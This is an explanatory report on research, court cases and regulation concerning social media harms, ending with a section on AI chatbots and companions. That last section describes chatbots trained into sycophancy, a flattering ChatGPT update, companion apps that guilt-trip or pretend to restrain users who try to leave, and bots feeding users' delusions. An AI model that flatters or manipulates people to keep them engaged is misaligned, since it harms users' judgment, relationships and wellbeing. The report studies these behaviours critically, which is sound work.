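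Division can also arise without a personalised recommendation algorithm. In 2025 Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam built a simple social network without one, whose users were language models with political profiles that could post, repost and follow one another. Like-minded users still clustered together, a few accounts gathered most of the followers, and extreme voices got more attention. Six remedies, including a chronological feed, brought modest improvements at best, and some made things worse. The simulation shows that following and reposting can be enough to produce these patterns, but it is weaker evidence about people, because language models learned how to behave online partly from text written on platforms with ranking algorithms.

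Trends over time also make social media unlikely to have been the main cause of polarisation in the United States. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reported in 2017 that American polarisation had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet. On seven of eight measures, it had grown more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. In later work on 12 wealthy countries over four decades, they found that dislike between parties grew fastest in the United States and fell in six of the others, although the internet spread in all of them. Social media therefore cannot be enough on its own to produce polarisation, but it could still have added to it. Older Americans have since joined Facebook in large numbers, and those who have never been online still watch politicians and television hosts who seek attention on X.

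### Evidence from other countries

Nearly all the ranking experiments took place in the United States, where two parties dominate politics and their supporters already strongly disliked each other. Studies elsewhere have found both harm and benefit. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, researchers paid people to leave Facebook during the 2019 commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups afterwards than those who stayed. The effect probably depended on how mixed their home town was, because people whose neighbours all belong to one group may meet members of other groups mainly on Facebook.

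A team including Joshua Tucker asked WhatsApp users in Brazil to stop opening pictures and videos in the weeks before the 2022 election. WhatsApp has no ranked feed, and rumours spread there largely through group chats. Participants saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs and their views of political opponents barely changed.

The most worrying evidence is about violence. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. In weeks when hostile posts about refugees were common on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily. This link largely vanished during local internet outages and Facebook outages, which is hard to explain if those towns were simply more hostile already. Surveys of a few thousand volunteers could easily miss an effect like this, because a handful of people can carry out an attack.

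### How much false news people see

False stories can spread faster than true ones and still make up very little of what people see. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied about 126,000 Twitter stories that fact-checkers had judged, and reported that the false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted than the true ones. They did not measure the share of false stories in an ordinary person's feed, and fact-checkers would never look at most of what appears there.

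To estimate that share, researchers usually count posts by source. In a July 2026 study in *Science Advances*, a team led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin did this for 231 million American adult accounts on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. They called a source untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had repeatedly caught it posting falsehoods. According to the University of Technology Sydney, such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram.

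Exposure to untrustworthy sources was very uneven. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23%, received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, or nearly six million accounts, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

Whether this exposure is "rare" also depends on the comparison. Participants in the team's experiment viewed about 250 posts a day on Facebook, so 1.1% is nearly three posts a day from untrustworthy sources, or about a thousand a year. Many of those posts will have been true, because the count includes everything an untrustworthy page publishes, even football scores. But the count excludes falsehoods from any source that fact-checkers had not caught publishing falsehoods at least twice. Fact-checkers had limited resources and published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020,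 although software then applied such verdicts to many similar posts.

### Whether it changes minds

For three months around the 2020 election, the same team removed posts by the untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, which cut exposure by about 70%. On each platform they tracked ten measures, including polarisation, trust in the media, belief in false claims and the ability to identify them. None changed, even among the people who had seen the most of this content, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

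Rizoiu calls the study good science but warns against reading too much into it. The experiment removed about three posts in 250, from feeds that Meta's emergency measures had already cleaned up, and looked for changes in beliefs that people had formed over decades. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees. The lead academics took no money from Meta, but the project's independent evaluator had earlier called the arrangement "independence by permission".

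Effects too small to detect in individuals can also matter when many people see the same post. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used survey experiments to estimate how much posts about COVID-19 vaccines discouraged people from getting vaccinated, then combined the results with Facebook's records of how many people saw each post. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged discouraged vaccination more per view, but far more people saw unflagged posts that raised doubts, many of them accurate stories from mainstream newspapers. One headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had nearly 55 million views. The researchers estimated that unflagged posts lowered people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total as flagged ones. The estimate is of intentions calculated from survey answers, not missed vaccinations, but the gap is large enough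 to take seriously.

### The argument that the harm is overstated

Watts had also co-written the best-known case against alarm, a 2024 *Nature* paper with Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, David Rothschild and Emily Thorson. They argued that the public debate rests on three misperceptions: that most people see a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are mainly responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation. They read the research as showing that exposure is low on average and concentrated among a small fringe with strong motives to seek such material out. They still wanted platforms held accountable for exposure within that fringe, where they thought the risk of real harm was greatest, and called for more research outside the United States and Western Europe.

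The 2026 figures support them on both average exposure and how concentrated it is. The vaccine finding makes this less reassuring, because the posts that did most to discourage people from getting vaccinated were not false news. A platform that deleted every falsehood would have left those posts up, and few people would want it to delete accurate reporting.

Their account of algorithms holds up less well. When they wrote, the strongest evidence was Meta's null results, and in Guess's experiment the newest-first feed had shown people more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed did. The later work on X found that its algorithm affects which accounts people choose to follow. If so, some of the seemingly independent demand for extreme content may have begun with a recommendation.

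Other psychologists think this argument sets too high a standard. Ullrich Ecker and six colleagues maintained in the same journal, in the same month, that misinformation threatens democracy more than skeptics allow. The two camps differ partly over what would count as harm. An experiment on 16,000 volunteers can show whether a typical voter's beliefs shift, but it cannot rule out that a false story about a stolen election will send a few thousand people to a parliament building.

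### Falsehoods made with AI

Generative AI makes false articles, pictures and videos almost free to produce. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that this would matter less than people feared, because false stories were already plentiful and reader demand limits their effect. The elections of 2024 fitted that prediction. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its partners fact-checked during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI.

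Those elections took place two years ago, and AI video has improved a lot since. The argument about limited demand also fits people who seek out false stories better than people who let a ranked feed choose for them. If software can produce a thousand versions of a rumour and post whichever gets the most replies, engagement-based ranking will help find the most effective version. The same technology can also help counter this, since Piccardi's and Stray's teams both used language models to identify the posts they moved.

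The problem has since become harder to measure. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts. The notes reduce resharing once they appear, but they usually appear after a post has spread. Bergeron-Boutin's team acknowledge that nobody could repeat their experiment there now and that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably". Their method depended on fact-checkers catching the same source twice, so it would never catch a network of AI-run accounts that replaces each account after a few posts.

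## What courts and regulators have decided, and on what standard of proof

American courts rarely hold a platform responsible for the falsehoods and insults its users post. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields companies from liability for what other people publish on their services. The First Amendment gives them a second defence, because choosing and arranging other people's posts can itself be protected speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court took that view of feeds that follow a company's own content rules, but did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do.

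### Suing over the product

Families began suing the platforms in 2022, and school districts and states followed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA states file lawsuits against social media companies*. To get past Section 230, the plaintiffs focus on the companies' own conduct, arguing that they built infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications to keep children on the apps and failed to warn anyone of the danger. The companies claimed immunity anyway, but in December 2024 a lead plaintiffs' lawyer in the federal cases wrote in Trial Magazine that this argument "has so far failed".

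Design and content are hard to separate. Before the first trial, the two sides disputed whether notifications were a design choice or content, MLex reported. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* quotes a defence lawyer who said that Facebook also has notifications and endless scroll, but that the plaintiff wasn't addicted to Facebook "because she isn't addicted to its content". This is a good argument that the features are not enough on their own to cause compulsive use. They may still contribute to it, since a girl might stay up until three only if she has both videos she likes and an endless feed.

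### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these cases to reach a jury was a bellwether, a test case that courts hear early to show how thousands of similar lawsuits may go. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram before she reached its minimum age of 13. She testified that she continually compared herself with others, withdrew from family and friends, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

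In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in how they designed or operated their platforms. It also found that the companies knew the platforms were dangerous for minors, or likely to be, and gave too little warning. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed, but California requires only nine to agree. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million to punish the companies. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. These percentages divide responsibility between the two companies and do not mean that Instagram caused 70% of Kaley's illness.

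Because of Section 230, jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw. This made the trial an odd test of the science, since much of the research suggests harm depends on what teenagers see. Jurors had to judge the effect of an endless feed separately from its content, an effect no published experiment has measured.

AP (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July 2026. Appeal courts mostly review questions of law, so the court is more likely to examine the line between design and content than to reconsider why Kaley became ill. Appeals can also end in a settlement for less than the jury awarded. *Up in Smoke*, a law review article comparing this litigation with the tobacco cases, describes a $152 million jury verdict against the cigarette maker Lorillard, which settled for $79 million during the appeal.

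### What a "substantial factor" is

Kaley's lawyers had to show that each company's negligence was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. They did not have to prove that social media was the only cause of her illness, or even the main one. California's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. Negligence generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

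A harm can have several substantial factors at once. Meta pointed to records of abuse at Kaley's home, but the jury could believe all of it and still find against Meta. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 users, 56 people fell ill only because they were both vulnerable and had an engagement-optimised feed, so both would be substantial factors in each person's illness.

The punitive damages required stronger proof, because California allows them only where there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The jury found that there was, but this finding concerns the companies' behaviour and is not further evidence that their products made Kaley ill.

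Studies of large groups can suggest how likely it is that one person's illness came from social media. If the pooled surveys described cause and effect, using social media for five hours a day would raise the risk of depression from 10% to 17%, so 7 of every 17 depressed heavy users (41%) would have been well without it. In the Millennium Cohort Study, girls who were heavy users had 2.65 times the risk, which would put the share at 62%, though that ratio is unadjusted. The share passes 50% only when the risk more than doubles, and some American courts have asked for a doubling in other injury cases. On statistics alone, a depressed heavy user's claim could therefore succeed or fail.

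The jurors also had Kaley's own account of running to the school bathroom to check her likes. The companies stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor, and YouTube's data showed that she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. Before the trial, the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had asked whether she could let ordinary witnesses testify that social media caused their mental health problems. Surveys that ask teenagers what caused their distress raise the same difficulty, because they also rely on people's own judgment of the cause.

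Even if the jury was right about Kaley, its verdict is weak evidence about the average teenager. In the earlier hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, any of the ten whom social media hurt could win a case like Kaley's, and the average effect would still be zero. The people who sue are also those who used the apps heavily and then fell ill, while people who benefited have no reason to sue. *Legal Challenges Continue Against Social Media Companies*, an article on the Syracuse Law Review's site, overstates the California and New Mexico verdicts by treating them as confirmation that social media can cause personal injury. The California jury accepted this for one woman, and the New Mexico jury considered a different question.

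### New Mexico's two cases against Meta

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The state's attorney general had sued in 2023, after investigators posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. The jury found thousands of violations of the state's consumer protection law, and each counted separately towards the penalty, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The $375 million is therefore based on the number of violations and does not estimate how much harm children suffered.

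In a second phase, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. In early August 2026 he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. He also ordered warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, for users under 18. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

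New Mexico also won a much larger penalty in October 2026, when a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The case did not concern teenagers' mental health, so adding the $25 billion to the child-safety penalties would greatly exaggerate what courts have decided about harm to young people.

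### Meta's settlement with the states

In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' claims that Meta had deceived the public and collected data from children under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Trial began in Oakland on 18 August, and the two sides settled in the second week. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on 26 August, the day she received it, calling it "fair, reasonable, and equitable", according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

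Under the main agreement, Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas's separate deal brings the total to about $18 billion. The legal scholar Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that the four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion. The guaranteed payment of about $1.17 billion a year is less than two days of Meta's revenue.

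PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the terms from the court documents. In most cases only a parent can loosen the defaults. The evidence in the last column comes from studies described earlier, few of which tested the same measure on the same age group.

| Change for users under 18 | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, not counting messages or videos of 22 minutes or more | Trials of cutting back found small average gains, mostly in adults |
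| No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages and settings | British teenagers with a curfew reported better sleep, but researchers did not assign them to it at random |
| Like counts hidden | Instagram staff saw no change in wellbeing when they hid likes |
| A choice of a newest-first feed from accounts the user follows | Adults spent much less time on both apps, and their political attitudes did not measurably change |
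| Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes | A short wait before an app opened made adults open it less |

The night block has better support than the hidden like counts, although like counts have received more public debate. The average American teenager spends about an hour a day on Instagram, so most will never reach the two-hour daily limit. Those who do can move to TikTok, as adults who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment moved to other apps.

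The agreement partly provides for this. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, Meta's limit falls to an hour per app and the night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the money also depends on further conditions and on those companies adopting the limits. If they don't, Meta keeps that money, though it has publicly urged competitors to do so.

Meta must offer the newest-first feed and the pauses by late December 2026. Florida did not join the settlement, so if Meta applies the limits only where it has to, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in Georgia or Alabama, which did join. An independent auditor will report on whether Meta complies, and the states will publish summaries, but someone else will probably have to measure whether teenagers feel or sleep better.

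Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement leaves open whether Instagram made anyone ill. A win for the states might not have resolved that question either, because they sued under children's privacy law and laws against deceptive business practices. Individuals and school districts can still sue.

### Why a settlement is weak evidence

A company may settle a case it expects to win. Suppose it thinks a plaintiff has a one in five chance of winning $10 million, and that it would spend $3 million on legal fees at trial. A trial would then cost it $5 million on average, so settling for less saves it money. In a bellwether case the company will pay even more to avoid a trial, because losing would encourage thousands of other plaintiffs.

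Since Kaley's verdict, the cases chosen for trial have ended before a jury decided them. The next two teenagers settled or dropped their claims. Breathitt County, Kentucky, the first school district chosen for trial, settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial was to hear the claims of a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who said they began using YouTube as early as age 3. TikTok, YouTube and then Meta settled with both. Snap settled in early November, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

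These settlements show that the companies wanted to avoid the risk of a trial, but not which part of a trial they feared. They may have worried less about the research on depression than about jurors reading their internal messages. According to Michigan Public, Kaley's lawyers showed the jury an internal Meta document that said the company had to attract children before their teens if it wanted to "win big with teens".

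### Addictive design in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to children and to mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the law and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has moved against both TikTok and Meta in 2026.

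| Date | Company | The Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Design, including infinite scroll, can put users on "autopilot" |
| 29 April | Meta | Instagram and Facebook fail to keep out children under 13 |
| 10 July | Meta | Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications breach the rules on addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | Recommendations risk exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content |

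The February, April and July findings were preliminary, meaning they were formal accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. *EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). As of early November, these cases appeared to be still open, with no fines reported.

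The Commission has to show that TikTok's design creates a serious risk and that the company has not done enough about it. It doesn't have to show that TikTok made a particular teenager ill. The lack of an experiment that switches off infinite scroll is a serious gap in the scientific evidence, but it is a smaller obstacle for the Commission. This approach also gives companies a reason to run such experiments, because they could use favourable results in their defence. Its weakness is that a regulator can require a change without knowing whether it will help anyone.

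### What each institution asks

| | Question | What would justify a yes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury | Did negligence help cause this woman's illness? | More likely than not, in the view of 9 of 12 jurors | Yes |
| European Commission | Has the company done enough about the risks of its design? | A serious risk the company has not reduced enough | Not enough, in its findings so far |
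| US Surgeon General, 2023 | Is social media safe enough for children? | Good evidence of safety | Too little evidence to tell |
| National Academies, 2024 | Does it change adolescent health across the population? | Consistent evidence of cause | Not established |

All four answers could be right about the same evidence. Suppose someone who had read all the research put the probability that social media harms the average teenager at 40%. If she thought wrongly clearing the platforms was four times as bad as wrongly restricting them, she should support a restriction, because her threshold would be 20%. As a juror, she would have to reject the claim if she had only that probability to go on. On a scientific committee, she would write that the evidence had not established harm, though she might still think the worry was sensible. *Social media and adolescent mental health* (Galea and Buckley,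 2024), by two people who worked on the National Academies' report, describes public concern as having arisen "not unreasonably".

The civil standard of proof that Haidt and Rausch recommend to their readers is easiest to apply to a question like the one Kaley's jury had. Those jurors spent about a month hearing witnesses whom both sides could question, and they had one person's medical records to consider. A reader deciding whether Instagram harms teenagers in general has neither advantage, but can still use the standard to judge how sure to be.

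### The research that the lawsuits cite

*Mental Health v. Social Media* (Richards, Niitsu and Kenworthy, 2025) collected every citation in the court filings of three prominent American lawsuits from 2023. The filings relied heavily on sources other than research, and few of the studies they cited showed that social media causes harm. They also presented social media as a threat to adolescents in general and paid little attention to differences between users, although many researchers have studied how social media affects marginalised groups.

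This is fair criticism of how the lawsuits described the problem to the public, but it is weaker evidence about what persuaded a jury. A complaint starts a case and only has to set out claims that could succeed if the alleged facts are true. Expert testimony and most of the internal documents come later. A company's emails would also count as a non-research source, yet they are the best evidence of what its managers knew, which matters a great deal in a negligence case.

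The plaintiffs have relied on those documents partly because the published research is hard to use in court. Experts told the ABA Journal that the families might struggle to prove that the features cause addiction, since much of the academic work shows only correlation. Smokers who sued cigarette companies in the 1990s did not have this problem, because scientists had agreed for decades that smoking causes lung cancer. Your Local Epidemiologist's *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* cautions against the tobacco comparison for this reason and describes the causal evidence on social media as "some, but not much".

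## How the same questions apply to AI chatbots and companions

Lawyers and researchers now make the same case against chatbots as against social media. Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language, and companions are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of these users used general assistants such as ChatGPT instead of companion apps.

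An engagement-optimised AI product is a chatbot, companion or generated feed whose maker trains or tunes it to raise use, retention or users' immediate approval. Companies have confirmed some of the ways this happens, but claims about others rely on leaks, unnamed employees or guesses about motive.

### How a chatbot comes to be optimised for engagement

Late in training, a chatbot writes several answers to the same message, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores come from people choosing which of two answers they prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

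Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeable answer in 60 of every 100 comparisons. The odds of the agreeable answer start at 0.25 (20 ÷ 80). The standard training method multiplies them by (60 ÷ 40)^β, or 1.5^β, where β is how strongly the company trains the model towards raters' preferences. The model then agrees with the mistake 27% of the time if β is 1, and 65% of the time if β is 5. A mild preference for agreement among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees with mistakes most of the time.

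OpenAI confirmed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that something like this happened to ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Tests on a small number of users went well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

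Four employees told the New York Times that users in those tests were also more likely to come back to the new version every day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The head of ChatGPT confirmed in an interview that OpenAI tracks how often people return. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, but does watch whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This shows that OpenAI measures one form of engagement, but not that it trains its models to increase it.

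*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai built a scoring model from users' behaviour and discarded replies that scored badly. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations grew up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

Meta has confirmed testing chatbots that message people first, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*. The chatbots write only to users who have sent them at least five messages, and only within 14 days of a conversation. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* reports that a contractor's leaked guidelines give the aim as improving "re-engagement and user retention".

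Companion personas are the hardest case to judge. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps. When users said goodbye, five responded by guilt-tripping them, hinting at what they would miss, or pretending to physically restrain them, and these replies increased engagement. The audit is good evidence of how the apps behave, but a model might have learned this behavior from its training text without anyone intending it.

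A company's motive also depends on how it makes money. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta has begun to make AI chats part of its advertising business. Meta therefore gains from longer conversations much as it does from longer scrolling. A company that sells subscriptions pays for the computing behind each reply and earns nothing extra from a longer chat, so it has more reason to want users to return next month than to prolong each conversation.

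### What the trials found

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported the first large trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The 981 people who finished averaged 5.3 minutes a day.

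Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. But the engaging voice also increased the time people spent, to 6.2 minutes a day from 4.3 with text. Comparing people at equal minutes leaves out this increase, which matters most if the worry is overuse.

Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and this result drew the most attention. But nobody was assigned to heavy use, so participants who were having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more because of it. On average, participants became a little less lonely and also saw less of other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues accept that the season could explain both changes. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished, which could also bias the results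 if people who came to dislike the chatbot dropped out.

Kirk and colleagues ran a stronger trial of the persona. They took Llama, a model whose internals anyone may modify, and added an adjustable setting that made it warmer and more inclined to seek a relationship, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to use one of five levels of this setting for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

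| Warm settings compared with cold ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it, first conversation (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health, standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
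| Social health, standard deviations | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People found the warm models less appealing over time but grew more attached to them, and neither kind of health changed measurably. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose with each year of release. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the setting that produced the most attachment.

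Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking for the model fell. About a quarter of people would fall into that group if both ratings drifted at random, so the comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people given a warm model than among those given a cold one. The researchers tested only for an increase, and an ordinary two-sided test would leave this result on the edge of statistical significance.

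A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, also found no overall effect on loneliness. Its 183 participants either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Longer studies have not used random assignment. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second, when intensive users also saw less of other people and had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues read this as companions crowding out human company. But they measured use, human contact and wellbeing at the same follow-up, so some people might have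 turned to the app because they had lost friends during the year. Heavier use at the start had no direct link with wellbeing a year later, and the indirect links were tiny, at 0.02 or 0.03 of a standard deviation.

Other studies find benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to attached users, cites two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Relief after a conversation can be real but temporary. In Kirk's trial, warm models improved people's mood more than cold ones did, but that advantage shrank over the month.

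### Flattery

Flattery creates a conflict for chatbot companies between what users like and what helps them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who used the flattering model were less willing to make peace with the other person, but they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would favor the flattering model, even though it made people less willing to reconcile.

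The worst cases involve delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people whose chatbot conversations had built up false beliefs. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. That figure cannot be applied to ordinary conversations, because the ones studied had gone wrong.

Warning people about chatbot flattery may not be enough to protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users who suspect the chatbot of flattery. These simulated users spiral into false belief much less often than trusting ones, but some still do. They also detect blatant flattery sooner than subtle flattery. Similarly, in the interviews and focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), real users who could describe the chatbot's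 constant validation still felt drawn to it. The paper's claim that companies intend this validation to keep people talking is an inference from how the products behave.

### What changes when the product is a chatbot

Research on chatbots, like research on social media, faces the problems of reverse causation and hidden subgroups. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion analysis to the MIT trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to detect emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most showed almost none. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. If a persona made one user in 100 worse off by half a standard deviation, the average would move by 0.005 standard deviations, which none of these trials could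 detect.

Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", companion users who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. A study that measured only loneliness would miss their problematic use.

Self-reports may become an even worse measure of AI use than they were of social media use. Mansfield and colleagues point out that AI is being built into the apps children already use at home and at school, so answers to a question about hours spent with AI would mean little. They suggest asking people to request their own data from companies, as privacy laws in several places allow, and donate it to researchers.

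Spillovers between users should be weaker for AI companions than for social media. A student who quits Instagram while friends stay on it loses touch with them, but a person who gives up a companion loses only the companion, so trials on individuals come closer to showing the effect of a rule that applies to everyone. Other people are still affected. When a flattered user decides not to apologise, the person owed the apology is worse off, and if companions do replace evenings with friends, the friends lose those evenings too.

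In the Los Angeles trial over social media, jurors had to judge the product without considering what other people had posted. A chatbot's maker supplies both the content and the design, since a flattering reply is part of both. Users still steer the conversation, so companies can blame harm on a user's messages or earlier illness, and the same argument arises over what counts as the "main cause". Experiments are easier to run on chatbots, however. Kirk and colleagues randomised both the model's warmth and whether people discussed personal matters or politics, which let them separate the effects of design and content on mental health. Nobody has yet done this for social media. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, whatever the model's warmth.

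Companies also hold a written record of everything a chatbot told a user, which researchers lack for social media. Outsiders rarely see these records. Phang and colleagues could study millions of conversations because four of them worked at OpenAI, and their software labeled the text without anyone reading it. But without a comparison group, they could not tell whether users who became more emotional over three months were responding to the model or to events in their lives.

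### Testing a warmer persona

Suppose a company tests a warmer chatbot persona for two weeks and average use rises from 10 minutes a day to 12. Users may be enjoying the conversations more or finding it harder to stop, and the company could find out which before releasing the persona.

A trial would randomly assign consenting adults to a chatbot's current persona or a warmer one. A third group could spend the same amount of time on something else, such as word games, to show whether either persona does any good. Four weeks would be too short, because in Kirk's trial the novelty was still wearing off and sadness at parting rose most in the final week. Twelve weeks would be a reasonable minimum, with another survey a month after the persona is withdrawn. The withdrawal should be gradual, because people have grieved when companies changed a chatbot they were attached to.

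The company should name a few main outcomes in advance: loneliness, symptoms of depression and anxiety, and hours spent with other people. It should also record sleep, distress at stopping, how often the model endorses false claims, and whether users, when asked on a Sunday, choose the warmer persona for the week ahead. It should not adjust the results for minutes of use, because the persona could do harm by increasing them.

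Researchers should also define the subgroups in advance, using data from before the trial, because the persona will change how much people use the chatbot. The subgroups should include people who start out lonely, people with depression or a history of psychosis, and the 10% of users who already use the chatbot most. Testing on minors should wait until the adult results are in.

With 7,000 people finishing in each group, the trial could reliably detect an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.15 standard deviations in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the sample. To get that many finishers, the company would need to recruit about 7,900 people per group at the completion rate in Kirk's trial, or about 18,000 at the rate in the MIT trial.

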